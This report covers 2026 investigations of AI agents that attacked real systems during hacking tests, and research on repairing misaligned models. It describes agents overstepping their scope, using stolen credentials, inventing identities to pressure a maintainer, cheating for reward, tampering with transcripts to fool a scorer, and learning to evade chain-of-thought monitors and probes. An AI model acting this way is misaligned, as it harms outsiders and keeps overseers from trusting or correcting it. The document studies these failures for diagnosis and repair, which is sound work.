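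Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This is a fairly easy test, since it is harder to distinguish a neuron for Colorado from one for the Rocky Mountains than to distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do respond to unrelated things.

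Other researchers have since supported part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also found a neuron that contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John, so a person who relied on it during a hacking investigation would miss what the neuron does.

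A model may be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the largest model, that comes to nearly 3 billion activations over a 10,000-token transcript, although many would come from the same neurons. Investigators would need software to find the few that mattered, and would then have to run the earlier checks on the results.

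An average rise in error of 2.9% on ordinary text could also hide a large change in behaviour on the unusual prompts that lead to incidents. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar concern and notes that the field began by trying to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Nobody has yet shown that neurons are as easy to read in those situations as in ordinary text. inneratom-ai is planning a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

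## Two investigations of 2026 compared

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to explain why agents taking hacking tests had broken into outsiders' systems. These systems were real, although none of the failures happened in public use. Anthropic's investigators read their models' activations, while OpenAI's investigators and the independent researchers it invited worked mainly from transcripts.

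### Anthropic's first explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described three incidents as closer to operational failures. On this reading, a misconfiguration had exposed Claude to the internet, and Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation, as it repeatedly wrote.

Anthropic withdrew this reading on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements. It now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

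The misconfiguration had still made the incidents possible, but Anthropic changed its view of whether the evidence available to Claude could excuse its mistake.

### What Claude Mythos 5 saw and what it wrote

Mythos 5 reached the open internet at about action 30 of 1,881. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package, and it succeeded more than 1,300 actions later. It needed a phone number to register an account and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, a step that an exercise would be unlikely to require. When 15 outside machines installed the package, the model treated them as scripted actors. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors checking new packages in isolated environments. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database.

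The separate copies of Mythos 5 shown each tool result on its own judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said so only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and did not raise the question for 27%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The investigators asked the copies to judge every result, while the original model did not have to. Unlike the copies, the original also had a fair reason for doubt, because its instructions said it had no internet access and its exercise had begun in a simulated network. The gap shows that context changed how the model interpreted the evidence, but some of that change was reasonable.

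The shift in the model's answers during the run is harder to excuse. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 that share had fallen to about 15%, although evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. It was almost zero when the model published the package. Some later changes coincided with compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. After the second compaction, the share jumped back to about 40%. The summaries may therefore explain some of the later changes, but the big drop came long before the first compaction.

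The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the investigators described its reply as a private note that the operators would not see (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). Sometimes it conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and the investigators asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it then said there was no risk at all. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%.

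Anthropic concluded that at least one of the model's two contradictory answers could not be an honest report of its beliefs. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Both findings are based only on black-box evidence.

### What would have stopped Mythos 5

The investigators then resampled the run from two points, one before the model had done anything harmful and one just before it committed to its plan. They edited the earlier tool results to include signs of either a real system or a simulated one, such as real or fake certificate information. At the second point, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs whichever signs it saw, and in one run it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

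The model abandoned its original plan only after a flat statement that a host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload its package in 22% of runs. This is consistent with a model that avoids real targets once it accepts that they are real. It also suggests that the model was strongly inclined to continue the task, since it could have stopped.

A reminder of the task's scope lost much of its effect after a single turn. The investigators inserted a message saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it read, in 55% after one further turn of its own activity, in 45% after two, and in 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action partly because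 it is already following it, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 incident and in one involving an internal research model. If so, a rule stated once at the start of a run of 1,800 actions may have little effect by the time it is needed.

### What the activations added

These experiments established that the model's stated belief that everything was simulated was poorly justified, but not whether the model doubted it while writing it. Anthropic used two white-box tools to look for such doubts.

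The first was the template lens, which showed elevated signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model had written no such hedges. The difference is only about three positions in a hundred. Calling something simulated is also an inference, so some internal signal for "probably" would be normal even in a model with no particular doubt.

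The second tool was an NLA. The model explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description contained a "this is real" signal that was absent from the surrounding text. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA described a real payment page that had just loaded.

Anthropic gave no control rate for this second result. It needs one because the verbaliser may have inferred from traces of the tool results that the systems were real, even if Mythos 5 had not. Running the NLA on the early part of the transcript, when the network was simulated, could provide that rate. If the NLA described that network as real just as often, the 19% would be very weak evidence that Mythos 5 thought the systems were real.

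The investigators also applied NLAs to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They looked for descriptions of rationalisation and counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA runs produced them on ten or more tokens. The count was 103 answers, or 4%. Some of the descriptions were of the model "building a justification for continuing".

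Anthropic itself set out a benign reading of the phrase "building a justification for continuing". In these answers the model is arguing that its environment is simulated, and it would probably continue the task afterwards. The phrase therefore describes the text accurately even if the model sincerely believes what it wrote.

Anthropic tried a comparison on the internal research model, which had also attacked outsiders. When asked whether it would go ahead if it were certain its target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 answers, but then continued its task in 210 of those 225. Ten of the 210 showed a stable rationalisation signal. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

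This does not rule out the benign interpretation, because a model that stops does not need to write a justification for continuing. The comparison may also have been small. If it covered only the 15 answers left over from the 225, a true rate of 5% would produce no signals nearly half the time.

Anthropic called the white-box results inconclusive on their own, since NLA outputs can contain made-up details and the lens only scores single words. It still thought the results weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, because they agreed with the results of the follow-up questions. For the 103 answers, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NLAs were applied to activations from follow-up answers of the same kind.

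### Permission, and a way to stop

After failing to break into a fictional company's system, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. When the investigators interrupted the attack with questions, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it was authorised to access the system. It usually guessed that the real company had made an arrangement with the organisers.

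The investigators therefore varied the evidence about permission as well as reality, and measured how often the model engaged with the real site.

| Added to the transcript | Any contact with the site | Attempts to alter data, scan it or bypass its login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a business that was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the site saying access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
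| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

This result is clearer than any in the Mythos 5 case. The investigators expected the business record to make no difference, and it made almost none. The cues about permission changed what the model did, which supports the model's own account of why it was attacking. The experiment also points to an obvious improvement in the instructions, which is to state which systems are in scope. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents had done so. Anthropic reported no white-box results for Opus 4.7 and did not need any to reach this conclusion.

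In two other incidents, the model had lost its target and had no working way to give up. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but this was partly luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of resampled runs. When the investigators changed the instructions to offer a command for ending a broken task without penalty, every run ended within four turns of the target disappearing.

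In the fourth incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to abort the task with a command that did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic has studied this case less closely. The model never claimed to be in a simulation, but it usually described its targets as part of the exercise.

### The search for a cause in training

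Anthropic found no single root cause in the training of Mythos 5, but it did find milder forms of biased reasoning there. A classifier flagged 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end, often because the model argued that the tests would not check some rule. If training had been rewarding such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

A closer match came from tasks in which the model operated simulated websites. Flaws had made some of these tasks impossible to complete as intended, and the model sometimes guessed passwords or used a colleague's payment card, reasoning that nothing was real. This happened in about 0.025% of all episodes. The model was right that those websites were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulations may incline a model to assume it is in one whenever it is uncertain. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining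 the model without these tasks.

Anthropic also decided to leave out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed. It now considers this a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse. Omitting these tasks would help explain why training didn't correct the tendency, but not where it came from.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Anthropic later examined Mythos 5's actions in AISI's July tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, the model affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the run where a software maintainer refused its malicious code, it had invented several people to pressure the maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported.

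AISI published its own inquiry on the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and based its main findings on the model's behaviour and written reasoning. The investigators started from the point just before the model submitted its code and edited the compaction summary it would read next. Up to 16 edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

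After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

This result is worse than Anthropic's from September, when one plain statement always ended the original plan. Placement may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. The scope reminders had already shown that Mythos 5 gives much more weight to what it has just read. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks also differed.

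Järviniemi and colleagues also checked the model's arguments. They listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real, so the text alone is good evidence of bias.

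Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear only in Mythos 5 and two other Claude models. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often.

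They suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to give good answers to direct questions without having the same effect on long, difficult tasks. If so, knowing what the model believes would not be enough to predict what it will do. Alternatively, the model may not work out that the maintainer is real until somebody asks. A well-tested method of reading the activations could distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the model had already worked this out during the attack.

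### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had much more text but less access to the main model, by a wide margin in both cases. Two staff members from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with their full chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' secret message board.

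About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their task was to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the software. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded from the transcripts that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

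Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. It identified four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

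OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this exercise. Adding the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service could reduce the attack rate more than a hundredfold. This is evidence that the agents' surroundings mattered, although OpenAI did not say which model it tested.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents' interest in the scorer also made the evidence less reliable. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it saw were small tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned another.

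There may have been more tampering than METR found. METR searched the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed some altered commands, including some by the agent that had founded the main board. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, which makes the model a questionable choice for the search. METR's datasets also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated tampering.

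The altered commands cast more doubt on what the agents did than on what they were thinking. The method could not hide its own setup steps or give an agent any output that was missing from its transcript. The agents also showed little interest in changing their chains of thought. METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

Reading the activations would not have revealed which command really ran. Investigators need records from outside the agent's control to establish that, such as Hugging Face's own server logs. But the altered outputs were the text that the model actually received, so recomputed activations might still have shown whether an agent represented a command as fake. Investigators could not have recomputed activations for any part of a transcript that an agent had erased. Some agents tried to erase parts of their transcripts, but METR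 saw no evidence that they had succeeded by 13 July, when the period it investigated ended.

### A model that nobody could query

METR could not query the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either, and has said publicly that it quarantined the weights. Isolating a model that had just broken into another company was sensible, but it also ruled out the most useful experiments, such as rerunning an agent without the message board, giving it a task it could solve, or offering it a way to stop.

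The two investigations reached similar conclusions about impossible tasks, but Anthropic's evidence was much stronger. Anthropic tested the explanation by giving its research model a way out, which the model took. OpenAI's 93% figure is consistent with the same explanation but does not test it, because agents with solvable tasks may have finished sooner and had less time to find the board.

In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) argues that the model in the Hugging Face attack looked unreadable only because nobody read it. Henry searched METR's report and OpenAI's technical report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He is right that, without reading the model's internals, the investigators depended on what the agents wrote. But they also could not run the model, which is a more basic limitation than not having its activations. According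 to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigators of such incidents need to be able to run every model involved, search the training data and interview staff. None of this requires white-box methods.

### Which conclusions depended on internals

Anthropic did not need activation readings to withdraw its July explanation. The evidence for biased reasoning came from the isolated tool results and the follow-up questions, and the evidence for recklessness from the actions and the resampled runs. The findings about permission in the Opus 4.7 case and about a way to stop were also black-box. The activation readings mattered to one further suggestion, that Mythos 5 and the internal research model may have known better than they wrote. For Mythos 5, the different answers in its private notes also gave this suggestion some support.

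That suggestion matters because a model that hides its doubts needs a different remedy from one that reasons them away. The evidence is too weak to choose between the two explanations. A stronger test would first check a "this is real" direction on cases where the answer is known, then steer Mythos 5 along it at the moment it committed to its plan. Anthropic ran a similar test using text. It inserted a statement that the situation was real into the research model's reasoning, and the model backed off every time. Anthropic reported no steering experiment on either model.

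None of the published conclusions about OpenAI's agents depended on the models' internals. The account of events relies on messages, transcripts and server records, and the account of the agents' motives relies largely on their written reasoning, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. The reasoning deserves more trust here because many of the agents wrote that their actions were unauthorised and carried on, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning excused what it was doing. OpenAI's agents also kept working on the scorer after they had the flags, which fits the motive METR attributed to them.

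The origin of this behaviour in the main model is much less certain. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. OpenAI found that complex cheating, like unauthorised communication, had become more common during training, and it believes the communication arose from training agents to work together. To test this, OpenAI would have to train a model without that collaborative training and see whether the agents still looked for one another.

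## Fixing the model

A developer often has to repair a model before anyone has found the root cause. For example, Anthropic found no single origin in training for Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it still had later models to train. Some repairs need only a rough idea of the cause, while others depend on knowing which training examples caused the behaviour or which part of the model produces it. The table starts with repairs that leave the model unchanged and ends with those that alter its internals. The times are rough and exclude testing.

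| Repair | What the developer has to know | What it may break | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or filters | What sets off the failure | Harmless requests, or other behaviour | Minutes to days |
| Corrected training data or rewards | Which examples or rewards taught the behaviour | Skills that came from the same data | Days to months |
| Further training on good examples | What the model should have done | Unrelated behaviour, and the fault may survive out of sight | Hours to weeks |
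| Direct changes to activations or weights | Which direction or weights the behaviour depends on | Anything else that uses them | Minutes to days |

### Instructions and filters

An instruction can work very well when the model lacked information. In the Claude Opus 4.7 experiments, an operator's note prohibiting access stopped all contact with the real company's site. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt which systems the model may touch. It also wants limits phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An order still applies if a description turns out to be false, as it did in all four hacking-test incidents.

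Instructions and filters leave the underlying tendency in place, so the model may find a way round them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of smaller misbehaviour, all with minimal effects on outsiders so far. In one, Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Blocking the shortening services would be quick and sensible, but it would not stop the model from finding other workarounds.

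### Correcting what training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. If a flawed task lets the model earn a high reward without doing the work, it learns to exploit the flaw.

In February 2026, while Claude Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training. Going back to an earlier copy is about the cleanest repair a developer can make, because it leaves no bad habit to suppress. Anthropic lost only three days of training, but it would have lost more if the habit had started months earlier.

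By that spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in its production mix for problems ranging from cheating to misconfiguration, and put them back only after someone had fixed them. Some flawed tasks still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

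To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several public Claude models. So flawed tasks can cause such failures. It is less clear that they caused the Mythos 5 incident, because the experiment used a very high concentration of flawed tasks and Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

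### Emergent misalignment, from cause to repair

The most complete example of diagnosing a failure and then repairing it comes from laboratory research. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset.) The model then gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

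At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples per subject (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the model:

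1. They ran the versions from before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts, and broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that had 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much more active each had become, and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original model along each of these, and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
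4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most effective feature was named the toxic persona because it was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the rest.

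Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. A nasty character is more likely to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens the model's imitation of that character, including the character's other behaviour.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary training repaired a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it for 30 steps on 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth of the number of insecure examples that had caused the problem, reduced its misalignment to 0%. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% after 35 steps.

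This repair did not need the feature, since an engineer could have trained the model on secure code and graded its answers without an SAE. The researchers also knew the cause from the start because they had made the bad data themselves. Steering with the feature was less reliable. It almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour in the insecure-code model, but not in the model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI said that adding a single direction can feel like a "blunt instrument".

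The feature was more useful as a warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active with as little as 5% bad data. The misalignment tests detected a problem only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer monitoring the feature could have cleaned the data before the model failed any test. The feature was also more active than usual in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model's misalignment score on the main test was 0%.

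The researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied the failure. They repeated the search without the 44 revealing prompts, comparing activations only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcastic characters still ranked in the top 100. Someone reading through those 100 might well have become suspicious, but the researchers did not test in this setting which features caused misbehaviour.

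The extra training may also just make a model forget its earlier fine-tuning. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that it had not forgotten completely. Training on another subject seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour but left part of the habit of writing insecure code. That habit remained even though the main misalignment score had fallen almost to zero, which should worry anyone planning a repair. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

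Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, the misbehaviour was obvious, and they had prompts that reliably triggered it. They do not claim that a little good training will fix other kinds of misalignment.

### Later tests of the same repairs

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the work on four open models. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice made them give misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering along a single well-chosen feature reduced that rate to about 1% in the best cases.

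The choice of feature matters a lot, and the most obvious one may not be the best. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) looked at features that had become less active after the bad training. The one that had fallen furthest normally activates at the start of each of the assistant's replies. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other features that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent, so restoring the lost assistant character worked better than the alternatives, at least in these models.

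A much simpler repair is to stop training sooner. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. Only two of the open models became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The researchers saved copies of the open models every few steps and found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had mostly learned the task. In the seven training runs where it appeared, the last copy without detectable misalignment had learned an average of 93% of the task (range 75% to 100%).

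The researchers could not get intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of the usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98% of the model's performance on the task.

Neither repair requires looking at the activations, but both depend on a good test of behaviour. A copy counted as safe if its behaviour did not differ statistically significantly from that of a model trained on secure code, and a small sample can miss a real difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early copy of one of the two susceptible models behaved much like the fully trained version, while the early copy of the other resisted them about as well as its secure-code counterpart.

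A white-box alternative uses an SAE to remove unwanted concepts during training. In earlier work on two models, this cut misalignment about tenfold and gave a better trade-off between safety and performance than early stopping. The method needs an SAE for each model and people to interpret the features, so it makes most sense for a developer that already has both.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether features can help a developer find the training text that caused a problem. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and similar themes. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same material did. So the texts that best match a feature may not be the ones that taught the behaviour,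 and deleting them might not fix the problem. The documents came from a public substitute for the models' real training data, which the developers have not released.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, and the arithmetic is the same as for the flattery direction:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the whole process can start from a plain description of the trait. Software uses this description to produce replies with and without the trait. Subtracting v from a live model's activations is ordinary steering, but the method has more interesting uses before the model is finished.

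One is to check training data. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a sample reply would make a model more flattering. The developer records the activations for the sample reply and for the reply that the model would have given by itself, and calculates

(h_sample − h_own) · v

If the sample scores 2.0 on flattery and the model's own reply scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the example pushes the model towards flattery. If the prompt asks for a wedding toast, both replies might score 2.0, so the difference is zero and the example can stay. Scoring the sample alone would have flagged the toast as well.

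Developers can also steer a model during training, by adding the unwanted trait while the model trains on the flawed data and removing it afterwards. Suppose the model starts with a flattery score of 1.0, and training on the data would normally change the weights until the score reached 2.0. If steering already adds the extra 1.0, training changes the weights much less in that direction. When the steering stops, the score should return to about 1.0, and the model keeps whatever else it learned.

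Chen and colleagues tested this on two small open models, with traits that included sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They found that steering during training lowered scores on a general-knowledge benchmark less than steering the finished model did. This matters because plain steering of a finished model often exceeded a 1% limit on benchmark losses in *How Far Can You Steer?*. The method still requires someone to name the trait in advance.

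Anthropic's August 2026 account of how it repaired its production training describes rolling back, filtering and rebuilding the tasks, and does not mention persona vectors. This approach is slower than using persona vectors, but it doesn't depend on having found the right vector.

### Editing the weights

Retraining is expensive and can introduce new faults, so a small edit to the weights responsible for a failure would be an attractive alternative. Orgad and colleagues count such editing among the most actionable uses of interpretability, but call it "not yet fully practical".

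The best-known methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table. An activation k (the key) goes in, the layer multiplies it by a table of weights W, and Wk comes out. To make k produce a new output t, the simplest edit is

W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

where (t − Wk)kᵀ is a table that holds every number in t − Wk multiplied by every number in k. Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly t. For any other key j, the output changes by

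(t − Wk) × (k · j) / (k · k)

If j is at right angles to k, this is zero and the edit has no side effect. But suppose k is the key for "the capital of Australia" and j is the key for "the largest city in Australia". If both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, the second fact gets 60% of a change meant for the first. Practical methods choose the edit so that it changes the outputs for common keys as little as possible, but superposition makes some overlap hard to avoid.

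Researchers first chose which layer to edit by causal tracing. They scrambled part of the input so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the answer came back. In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that tracing was little help in deciding where to edit, because edits often worked as well or better in layers where it had found little sign of the fact. Tracing shows which activations carry the information during a run, but an edit only has to change the output, and it may be possible to do that at several places in the model.

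Similar gaps have since appeared in work on behaviour. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, a feature's change in activity after the bad training did not predict how strongly it would steer the model. A feature's power to cause misalignment also did not reliably predict its power to cure it. OpenAI found that many features that were good at curing misalignment caused little of it when steered the other way.

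Searching for where a failure is located in the model is still useful. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the features that had changed most and picked about 30 per model. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. In three of the models, they also tried random features from the same most-changed group, which produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. Anthropic was more precise with Claude Haiku 3.5, where steering against only the refusal feature it had traced undid most of the wrong answers. A developer can use the search to shortlist possible edits, but has to test them to choose one.

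A less delicate way to change the weights is a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that is trained while the original ones stay fixed. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of learning a separate change for each, an adapter of rank 32, the size Schreiber and Goldstein used, learns two thin tables with about 262,000 numbers in total and adds their product to the original table. *Persona Cartography* (2026) uses adapters to raise or lower personality traits such as agreeableness. If an adapter does harm, the developer can remove it and restore the original model exactly. But agreeableness affects nearly everything a chatbot writes, so adjusting it may change far more than the fault requires.

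### Training against a detector

A developer with a good detector for a failure can use it in training by penalising the model whenever the detector fires. The model can then avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in a way that the detector misses.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its runs and a detector catches 90% of these, so it flags 18% of all runs. After training, it flags 1%. If the detector still catches 90% of the misbehaviour, the true rate has fallen to about 1.1%. But the model might still be misbehaving in 20% of runs, with the detector now catching only 5% of them. Both cases produce the same flag rate, so a developer who relies on it could become more confident in the model when training has only made the detector worse.

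A model can learn to hide misbehaviour without planning to. Training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty, and a slight change in wording may be easier to learn than giving up a shortcut that earns reward. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning the cheating but continued to cheat.

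A probe can also fail after further training. Training changes the weights, which determine the activations, so a model can come to represent the same plan in a direction that the probe doesn't measure.

Developers can apply this pressure by mistake. Anthropic discovered that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's chain of thought. It tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. When the company later added a classifier to its higher-risk training tasks to catch escape attempts, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion, but did not explain how.

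Experiments with lie detectors suggest that the penalty can work. Models became more honest when the detector caught most lies, when they learned from a fixed set of replies instead of trying out new ones, and when training strongly penalised drift from the original model. Under other conditions they learned to evade the detector. A strong penalty on drift has also prevented evasion in experiments with reward hacking.

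These conditions make some sense. A model that doesn't try out new replies has fewer chances to produce one that the detector misses, and disguising a behaviour may require a larger change to the model than the drift penalty allows. After an incident, though, the original model is the one with the fault, so a penalty that is too strong also preserves the fault.

A safer approach is to use the detector to find the cause and then fix that. If a probe flags cheating on a training task, the developer can repair the task so that cheating no longer earns reward, as Anthropic tries to do. The model then gets no reward for evading the probe on that task. Some selection for evasion remains, because tasks on which the model cheats without triggering the probe stay in training and keep rewarding that cheating.

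The other common proposal is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check the model afterwards. In the example above, a held-out detector that catches 80% of the misbehaviour would flag 16% of runs if the model had only learned to evade the first detector, and about 0.9% if it had really improved. But if both detectors are probes on the same layer, built from the same examples, a model that learns to evade one might well evade the other too.

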